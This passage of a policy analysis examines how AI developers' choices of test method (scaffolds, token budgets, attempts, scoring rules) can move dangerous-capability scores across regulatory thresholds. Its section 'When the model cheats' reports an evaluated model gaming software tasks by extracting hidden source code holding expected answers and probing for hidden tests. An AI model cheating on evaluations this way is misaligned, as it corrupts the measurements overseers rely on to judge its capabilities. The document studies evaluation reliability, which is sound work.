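Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an agent with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their main example is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents of such pay expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. Some agents manipulate the measure itself, as a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

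In general, rewarding a task becomes less attractive when competing tasks are harder to measure. In one version of the model, a homeowner hires a contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure. The owner can measure punctuality, but the best contract still pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, because any such bonus would draw all of the contractor's attention to the schedule.

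A floor on test methods could have the same effect. It can set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum computing budget, but it can hardly set a minimum for the hours a good engineer spends looking for a better scaffold. If engineers spend those hours meeting the minimums instead, the developer may comply fully and elicit less of the model's capability.

The size of this effect depends on whether work on one task makes the other harder. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding a measured task is more attractive when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier. A developer that must build a serious harness for the required tests may find open-ended exploration easier, because most of the software already exists. A floor that only requires thousands of repeated runs does not make exploration easier in this way.

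The paper also explains why a bureaucracy's rigid rules can be a sensible response to poor measurement. An employer may find it easy to ban personal phone calls in the office but hard to limit them to 2% of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure an employee's main work, the more side activities an employer should ban, including some that a perfectly informed employer would allow. Outsiders have trouble judging the quality of elicitation, so a flat ban on testing agents without tools, for example, may be worth having even if such tests are occasionally informative.

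The displacement model borrows only part of this theory. It has no employer paying for performance, and lenient testing does not itself make lenient interpretation harder or easier. The developer shifts from one to the other because it still has to close the same gap.

### A minimum on one company or on two

A rule can also shift effort between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. The creator invests in safety, then the specialist adds to it, and they share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. Each company's cost is proportional to the square of its own contribution. The model covers investment in safety, not testing, and no one in it can make a system look safer than it is.

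In the simplest numerical case, the two companies reach a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If they share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. A regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The creator no longer needs to contribute, because the specialist still earns slightly more by reaching 0.49 alone than by dropping out. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the creator comes out ahead because it gives up only a little revenue and saves its entire investment.

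The fall in that case is tiny, but it can be larger. If the companies split revenue equally, the same equations imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. A minimum of 0.38 would lower safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the creator prefers to invest as before, and the rule has no effect. The rule also cannot backfire when the minimum is at or above the level the companies would reach without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the version with safety alone and quadratic costs, some weak minimum on the specialist backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue, however unequally.

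Minimums on both companies can have the opposite effect. In the same numerical case, Laufer and colleagues require the creator to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the total to 1. Safety rises from 0.50 to 1, and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more if the other did, but neither could trust the other to follow through until the rule required it. This gives companies a reason to ask for regulation that binds their partners as well as themselves.

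Something similar could happen in testing. If a rule set a minimum only for outside evaluators, a developer might do less of its own elicitation and leave the work to them, even though it knows the model better. Whether this would happen depends on how the developer gains from good testing. The safety model assumes that both companies earn more when the system is safer. That assumption does not carry over to testing, because a developer near a capability threshold may lose money when a test is more accurate.

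### Three quantities to measure

The selection model's results depend heavily on the spread between methods. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, the lowest of ten scores would fall below the threshold 21% of the time instead of 82%, and at 20 points, 98% of the time. Experiments that change only the method can estimate this spread, but they need to cover the methods that developers would plausibly choose. Ten prompts in the same harness may share most of their errors, in which case picking among them would help a developer much less than the model assumes. Whether a regulator could correct for selection by moving the threshold depends on whether the errors run mostly downward.

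The burden on a developer of using the choices that a rule leaves open is harder to estimate. In the displacement model it is the coefficient on y, but in practice it depends on who reads the developer's reasoning, what they can see and what happens if they object. Real cases of displacement would show whether developers find this burden small. A useful study would compare borderline results before and after a rule fixed the method, since clear results leave less to interpret.

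The cost of crossing a threshold also determines whether a given limit changes the verdict. This cost will differ between companies and thresholds. The relevant amount is the loss managers expected while they could still choose how to test. Internal forecasts from that period would be better evidence than an estimate made after release, because by then the company may have found cheaper safeguards or lost customers for other reasons.

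## Experiments that change only the test method

A developer can gain from choosing its test method only if changing the method changes the same model's scores. Several researchers have measured the size of this effect. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, and analyzed 60,112 scored answers. He pre-registered the experiment by publishing his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

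Gringras's four benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). He left out tests of dangerous capabilities because the results could show people new ways to attack. The experiment is still relevant because three of the four benchmarks have fixed answer keys, so their scores should be easier to measure reliably than a score for help with a weapon.

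Gringras registered one set of questions as a sycophancy test but later noticed that they tested knowledge of facts about AI models instead. He added a proper sycophancy test and kept the original set as a control. A regulator that had written the original questions into a rule would have had to amend the rule.

### Scaffolds for short questions

Each model answered questions in four set-ups. In the direct set-up, it received only the question. In ReAct, a common scaffold, it worked in a loop and could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the question's text. In the critic set-up, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the results.

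With direct questions, 75.9% of answers were safe on average. ReAct and the critic each lowered that share by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Much of the map-reduce loss seems to have come from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the options usually disappeared when a model split a question up. Gringras checked 423 of the partial questions and found signs of answer options in only eight, although half of the original questions had them. When he restored the options in a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

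A damaged question makes a model look less safe on these benchmarks, but in a dangerous capability assessment it would make the model look less capable and therefore safer.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If a floor prescribed one scaffold for everyone, no single correction could make up for such differences.

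The wording inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls to the model constant and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. The strictest instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions in all six models, by 2 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. Models began to answer that they could not tell, even when the passage contained the answer. A mild instruction changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points.

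### Question format and scoring rules

In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the sycophancy score from 33.7% to 53.3%, the truthfulness score by 5.7 points and the bias score by 4.8 points. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 9.2 points. These differences don't isolate the effect of question format because the grader also changed. A program read the multiple-choice answers, and another AI model judged the open-ended ones.

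The format even changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 on sycophancy in multiple choice, 57% to 42%, but lost to it in open-ended form, 60% to 75%.

Changing the scoring rule can change the results even when the models' answers stay the same. An earlier version of the paper used a keyword search to decide whether a model had refused, although the registered plan called for an AI judge. When Gringras rescored the responses with the judge, four of his five exploratory findings changed. A 14-point fall on one measure for DeepSeek V3.2 became a 4-point rise, and an apparent leak of information between the steps of a scaffold shrank from 39% of cases to 4%. A second AI judge agreed with the first on about 95% of a sample, which suggests that the keyword search was the main source of error.

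Plain mistakes can distort results more than either. A bug in the program that read the answers created a false 48-point gap in one set of results. Gringras found it by reading the models' responses next to their scores.

Before collecting data, he had listed 29 analysis choices that a researcher could defensibly make in more than one way. Six concern scoring, including which model acts as judge and where the scorer cuts off long responses. The others concern the statistical model, the data, the cleaning of responses before scoring, and the configuration of the runs. With only two options for each, these choices would allow more than 500 million different analyses.

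Gringras tried a small part of them. He first varied which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and whether an unreadable answer counts as unsafe. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18 resulting analyses, but the estimated fall in the odds of a safe answer ranged from 27% to 49%. In a wider set that varied nine choices, it lowered safety in 249 of 256 analyses. The analyst's choices therefore hardly affect the direction of the effect, but they do affect its size, which matters because whether a model has reached a capability threshold depends on how large a measured result is.

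### Scaffolds for longer tasks

Scaffolds seem to matter more when a model cannot finish the task in one reply. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave 139 of its questions to five models, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds included ReAct, one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and one that had the model write a full plan before using any tools.

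On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus gained more than Anthropic's smaller models.

The 28-point gap mixes the effect of the scaffold with that of the tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, both planning scaffolds improved on ReAct by nearly the same amount for Opus, which would be consistent with the tools accounting for most of the improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, offers a cleaner comparison between two scaffolds with the same tools. On the easier questions, it scored only 23% when it had to plan everything first, clearly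 worse than with the planner, actor and rater.

The gap also depends on a scoring rule that excludes runs broken by a fault in the software connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus shrinks from 28 points to 14.

These results give a rough estimate of the spread to use in the selection model. If scaffold effects are normally distributed, a 6-point range across three scaffolds suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, and a 28-point range suggests about 17. Three scaffolds are too few for a good estimate, but a developer whose model resembled Opus would have far more to gain from choosing among scaffolds.

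Starace also cites two earlier comparisons. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 scaffolds and found that changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the models' ranking stable. Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires the absolute score, though a buyer choosing between models may need only the ranking.

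Gringras's questions rarely needed tools, which is probably why most of his scaffolds changed the results so little. Written tests, such as OpenAI's four task sets for the High threshold in biology, are closer to his experiment, and their format and scoring rule deserve the most attention. Tests of hacking or automated research are closer to GAIA.

### One model, two official scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the organization's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

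The better result was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. On GAIA, ReAct was usually less accurate than the scaffold that planned first, even though it made about 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, against about 6 for the other scaffold. In both cases, a rule that only required developers to spend more would not have led them to the better set-up.

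Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to the harness. It describes how retained reasoning and condensed conversations tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had been puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at these games. It also had a commercial reason to investigate, because high scores help sell models. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%. A surprisingly low score on a weapons test would give a developer no such commercial reason to investigate.

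Astra's two scores suit different purposes, so a floor could require both. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and TNW points out that a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a capable user could obtain, because the adapter's features are part of the interface OpenAI sells to software developers.

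### Computing budget

AI models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually limit how many an agent may use on a task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how raising this limit changed the estimated 80% time horizon on the institute's hacking exercises. This horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a skilled human, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had used the lower limit in its earlier estimates.

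A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for a threshold. The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a network attack, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. If each doubling added 5 points, a model that started at 30% would need four doublings, or 16 times the original budget, to reach a pass criterion of 50%. AISI warned that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks, one on a corporate network and one on an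 industrial control system. Performance again rose with the budget, and AISI saw no plateau.

A regulator could easily write a minimum number of tokens into a rule, but the number would soon be out of date because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. AISI estimates that progress in hacking over the past year looks about 60% faster when models are tested with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Tests run at a fixed minimum would therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

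AISI is instead trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. The floor would then require testers to add computing until performance levels off, rather than use a fixed amount. If performance is still rising at the largest budget testers can afford, someone would still have to decide how much an attacker could spend.

The effect also varies by subject. Raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved scores on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a health care benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. A single budget rule for every type of threat would therefore waste money on some tests and underfund others.

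### Repeated attempts

If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any given attempt, it scores 10% under pass@1 and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, under pass@10. If passing required solving half the tasks, the model would fail under pass@1 and pass under pass@10.

This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the model and that the attempts are independent. If the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, pass@10 is also 10%. With independent attempts, a model that scores 10% on pass@1 could therefore score anywhere from 10% to 65% on pass@10, and testers have to run the extra attempts to learn the actual score.

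Readers who see only the higher figure have the same problem. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). If the attempts were independent, Astra's average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 70% to 99%.

A rule that fixes the number of attempts also has to define an attempt. Fifty million tokens can cover one long attempt or twenty attempts of 2.5 million each. The long attempt gives the model more room to explore and correct mistakes, while the short ones give it more chances to succeed at least once. If a rule required ten attempts but didn't specify their length, a developer could comply while making each one too short for the hardest tasks.

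### When the model cheats

Testers must also decide what counts as solving a task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests its work had to pass.

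METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

Each way of handling a shortcut can mislead. Counting the attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it might also have been able to do the task properly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative to METR, which made the interval extremely wide.

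If a rule set the threshold at 40 hours, a working week, Sol would fall below it under METR's usual method and above it under either alternative. The choice of method also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

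METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That judgment may well be right, but a pass criterion based only on the time horizon could not have produced it. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so testers could still influence the result even under a fixed rule for scoring cheating.

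### Biology tests

Much less of this evidence concerns biology. One exception comes from the tacit-knowledge test, where OpenAI's treatment of refusals changed Astra's score by 27 points and moved it across the threshold.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much a model helps people by dividing the performance of test participants who have the model by that of participants who do not. They expect this ratio to depend on the scaffold, the computing budget, any further training of the model, and how much practice participants have had with it. They ask researchers to specify these conditions in advance and vary them where possible, but they do not measure how much each one matters. They think companies' existing studies cannot be meaningfully compared because their tasks and criteria differ so much.

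A developer can also choose which resources the comparison group gets. Suppose 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and 5% of the comparison group complete it without the model. The ratio of the success rates is 6. If the developer gives the comparison group better manuals and 10% succeed, the ratio falls to 3. Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. With a pass criterion at that level, the model would fail the first test and pass the second. They recommend giving the comparison group web search and other commonly available resources, which a rule could specify.

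### Which choices a written rule can fix

The experiments used different models, tasks and units, so any ranking of their effects is rough. The table lists effects on time horizons first and then effects on scores, with the largest at the top of each group.

| Choice | Effect | What a written rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| How to score cheating | 11.3 to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Fix the scoring, though detecting the cheating takes skill |
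| Tokens per task | About 2 to 14 hours on AISI's hacking exercises | Set a minimum or a stopping condition |
| Number of attempts | Up to 55 points in the calculated example | Fix the number and the minimum length |
| Memory features of the harness | 37 points for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Require known features, though finding new ones takes skill |
| Scaffold and tools | 6 to 28 points on the harder GAIA questions | Set a baseline, though improving on it takes skill |
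| How to count refusals | 27 points on one of OpenAI's biology tests | Fix the treatment |
| Instructions for reviewing answers | 2 to 22 points on bias questions | Very little |
| Question format and its grader | About 5 to 20 points | Require both formats |
| Splitting questions into parts | 7 points on average | Require a check that no part of the question is lost |

Several of the largest effects come from choices that a regulator could settle by setting a number or a convention, such as how many attempts and tokens to allow and how to treat refusals. Following such rules takes no special skill from the tester, and an outsider with the records could check compliance.

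Choices that depend on skill are harder to regulate because a rule can require effort but not success. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research and less on the others. A regulator could require every developer to spend that long, but a poor engineer could do so without improving the score. Someone also has to read the records carefully to notice that a scaffold has dropped the answer options or that a model has found the hidden tests.

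The boundary between the two groups moves as people publish what they learn. Once OpenAI had explained how two settings tripled Sol's score, any regulator could have required developers to test with them. A more general rule could require at least the tools and settings that a developer recommends to its own customers. But such a rule can only follow discoveries already made. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI published the better settings at the end of July, although it knows its own interface better than anyone and wanted a high score. A floor written between those dates might well have required the weaker harness.

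## What developers' reports and outside re-tests show

Most of the people who ran those experiments had no stake in the results, but developers have a stake in theirs. Their published reports record some of the choices they made when a high score could have hurt them. Occasionally, an outside team or the developer itself has also scored the same model again.

### What a reader of the reports can check

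In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what outside experts need to know about a chemical or biological test to judge it. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, all three settled the disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

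For 16 of the 23 checklist items that applied, at least one report met the item in part or in full. No report met the other seven, which include the items most relevant to developer discretion. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation, and none stated concretely what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Readers couldn't tell how hard the company had tried to elicit the model's capabilities, or how high the scores would have had to be to change its conclusion.

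Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have innocent reasons for withholding elicitation details, since the details might help attackers or competitors. They propose that a company give the full details to an independent third party, which could then vouch for the work publicly. As for the missing conditions, OpenAI had cutoffs but used them internally. Anthropic published cutoffs for many tests but didn't explain how it would combine several results into a verdict.

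The companies wrote these reports before the checklist existed. Reed and colleagues chose these three because they were unusually detailed, and some other developers had published too little to compare.

Outside testers disclose only slightly more than developers do. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the testers, the method and the circumstances, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes averaged about 0.98 over all items, and the thirteen by developers about 0.80. Across all 20 reports, descriptions of the method averaged 1.15, but descriptions of the testers' access and resources averaged only 0.35. All seven outside reports scored zero on explaining how the testers got the job and who paid them. These scores rate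 only disclosure, so a team that did excellent work could still score low.

### One virology test in two formats

In SecureBio's virology test, models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The easier format has one correct answer per list, while the harder format requires a model to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. OpenAI used the easier format in its o3 report, and o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, which it recommends, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling, which would hide a better model's advantage.

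SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI did not ignore it. But Anthropic had already used the harder format for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, two months before the o3 report. Anthropic noted in that model's system card that the major laboratories shared the test through the Frontier Model Forum. Google used the easier format for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies with access to the same test were therefore running it differently within a few months of each other.

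The easier format also gave o3 the higher score, which would normally make a model look less safe. The easier format is reassuring only if the developer compares the new model with an older one it already considers harmless. If it compares the model with human experts instead, the easier format gives a more alarming result, especially if the experts took the harder one. Whether a method favors the developer can therefore depend on the pass criterion, and a rule that fixes the format but not the comparison may do little.

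Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found Gemini ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Their comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because the experts took it in the harder format.

Google's reasoning makes the missing comparison important. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a model that cannot answer such questions is less likely to be able to cause severe harm, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. The questions are therefore useful only while the model does badly on them. Once it matches the experts, the verdict has to rest on other evidence. Here that evidence was specialists' judgment that Gemini did not "consistently or completely" help with the key steps, which Google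 reported in words, without scores.

### Scores that rose on a second look

In 2025 an independent critic of AI companies' testing collected several cases in which the testing method seemed to lower a score. The critic called these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. The companies' own reports confirm parts of these cases and add explanations.

Two of the cases involve RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches the model's starting solution, and 1 matches a human expert's. On four of these tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older model. The difference between the two testers' scores for that model was about ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

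Anthropic wrote that differences in internal infrastructure prevented direct comparison of its scores with METR's, and that it hoped to reduce these differences. It did not say how much of the gap in scores the differences explained. The critic suspected weak elicitation but admitted not having investigated how METR reported its results.

Google's experience suggests that scoring may explain part of the gap. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, then corrected it to 0.73 in May 2025 after recalculating it by METR's methodology. According to the critic, the new figure credits the model for several attempts, while the old one counted a single attempt. If the scoring convention alone can raise a score about fivefold, Anthropic's and METR's teams might have elicited similar performance and still published very different numbers.

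The correction did not change Google's conclusion. In the revised card, Google still put Gemini at roughly 10% to 30% of expert performance on average, and still cited the model's "poor median performance" to argue that it probably could not speed up AI research enough to reach the threshold. Both figures can be right, since a model may usually do badly and sometimes do well. But the higher figure is more informative for a researcher who can run a model several times and keep the best result. Google did not say which figure should count.

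In the same card, Google did use repeated attempts on SWE-bench Verified, which companies use to advertise their models. Google's scaffold generated several solutions and had the model choose among them. One benchmark is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern of OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3, where a commercially important score got extra attention. The comparison would be more informative if companies disclosed how many hours they spend on elicitation for each kind of test.

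Google also noted in the card that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had become significantly better at the company's hacking tests since its first report on the model. It said the likely reasons were improved training and a better scaffold. Better training changes the model, so only the part of the improvement due to the scaffold counts as under-elicitation.

The largest jump in scores is older and occurred on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark of hacking skills. Meta's researchers concluded from low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, then built a better scaffold that raised the top score from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on a set of advanced memory flaws. Barnett and Thiergart cite the buffer overflow result.

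Although their result refuted the low scores, Glazunov and Brand agreed with part of what Meta had concluded from them. They thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact on real security research. According to the critic, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation in the next version of the benchmark but used the same method again. Meta knew by then how much difference these additions could make, so inexperience is a weaker excuse for the second version than for the first.

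Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* reports that the re-test used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Meta had little direct reason to make a competitor's model look harmless. A company that gives away its own models might welcome the general conclusion that language models pose little danger, but poor elicitation by testers who had not yet learned better methods explains the first result just as well.

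### Results close to a stated line

Anthropic assessed whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter than the safeguards the model had. The company kept some of its thresholds for weapons tests confidential but published others, so readers can see how near the model came to those.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 software problems that take over an hour | Solves more than 50% on average | 23% |
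| Removing near-duplicate data | 20% of trials succeed | 4 of 30 trials, or 13% |
| Long virology task | Under 50% rules danger out, over 80% rules it in | 69.7% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least matches experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Planning trial with human participants | Group with the model averages 80% | 50% and 57% in two groups |

On the software problems, Anthropic averaged over repeated runs, so a problem that the model solved in one run out of ten counted for a tenth. It had earlier planned to count a problem as passed if the model solved it at least once in ten tries, because someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. An average of 23% could mean a score anywhere from 23% to about 93% under the older rule, depending on how the successes were spread over the problems. The change may or may not have kept the model under the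 50% line.

Anthropic's wording supports using the average. The threshold concerned a model that can "reliably" do most tasks that would take one of the company's entry-level engineers two to eight hours, and an average measures reliability better than the best of ten attempts does. For its hacking exercises, the company counted an exercise as solved if any of up to 30 attempts succeeded, and an attacker can often retry. The two rules therefore suit the two threats reasonably well. Publishing the results under both rules would have taken almost no extra work, because the company had already run each software problem many times.

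The data task score came closer to its threshold, as Anthropic acknowledged. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed in four or fewer of 30 trials about a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the model's true rate was below 20%. Running more trials would have been an easy remedy, and a common floor could require them whenever a score falls within the margin of error of the threshold.

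In the planning trial, participants had 12 hours to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The groups without the model averaged 24% and 27%, and the model roughly doubled those scores. Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement in a realistic trial would signal significant additional risk and that anything up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. But one participant with the model scored 91%. A group average gives little weight to one very high score, even though one person might be enough to cause harm. Anthropic answered that every plan, including those written with the model, still contained critical failures.

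Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so well on four groups of biology questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark, that Anthropic declared them saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Anthropic used the same four groups again in its next report, on Claude 4. According to the critic, the company did not mention its earlier statement there and simply described its models as below the threshold.

A company can reasonably repeat a saturated test to compare successive models, but the result cannot support a claim of safety. Reed and colleagues found that these questions were the best documented of the biology tests in the Opus 4 report, meeting 11 of 23 checklist items at least in part. Even so, readers could learn only from the previous system card that the developer had already given up on the test.

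### What companies promise about elicitation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion covers how well a company justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match what a realistic attacker could do. On this criterion, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. The five zeros are consistent with METR's count of the frameworks that promise full elicitation.

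The frameworks were weaker at explaining how further training, new scaffolds or similar techniques would affect the companies' assessments. No company scored above 50% on this, and seven scored 10% or less. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet the test protocols. All twelve scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and without suppression.

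Such ratings cover what companies have written, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also depend more on whether a commitment is present than on its quality. OpenAI had the best score for elicitation, yet its o3 report did not give full elicitation details. These findings are compatible because a company can elicit well and describe it poorly. They also mean that an outsider cannot conclude from a good framework alone that a particular model was tested well.

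The spread between companies is encouraging for anyone drafting a common floor. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, against a median of 18%. A regulator could take much of a minimum standard for elicitation from text that OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft has already published, and those companies would find it hard to argue that such a standard can't be written. The gain would come mostly from companies with no written framework. The standard would help less with the cases above, since two of them come from Anthropic and Google, which have frameworks and test more openly than most.

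### What changed by 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra publishes the cutoffs for its biology tests, which addresses one of Reed and colleagues' criticisms of the o3 report. Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but one card from one company is not enough to show that the industry has improved.

Outside tests of the 2026 models do not show that outsiders generally find more than developers. When Irregular used Astra to attack hardened software, its results were more reassuring than those of OpenAI's own experts, and METR did not overturn OpenAI's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol.

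The token limit in UK AISI's earlier hacking tests also held down its estimates, even though the institute has no product to protect. If a developer had published those lower figures, critics would probably have suspected a commercial motive.

The better result seems to come from whoever has the better scaffold, more computing or a stronger reason to keep looking. That was METR in the RE-Bench case and Project Zero in the CyberSecEval 2 case. For the newest models it is often the developer, which knows the system and has the resources for long runs. An outside re-test with a small budget can then produce a lower score than the developer's and make the model look safer than it is, so a floor would have to apply to outside evaluators too.

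### When developers accepted the stricter verdict

Developers have also classified models as more dangerous than their evidence required. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In both cases it acted as a precaution, without conclusive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and it later did the same with Astra in biology. Anthropic accepted that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities in biology but judged the smaller Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold.

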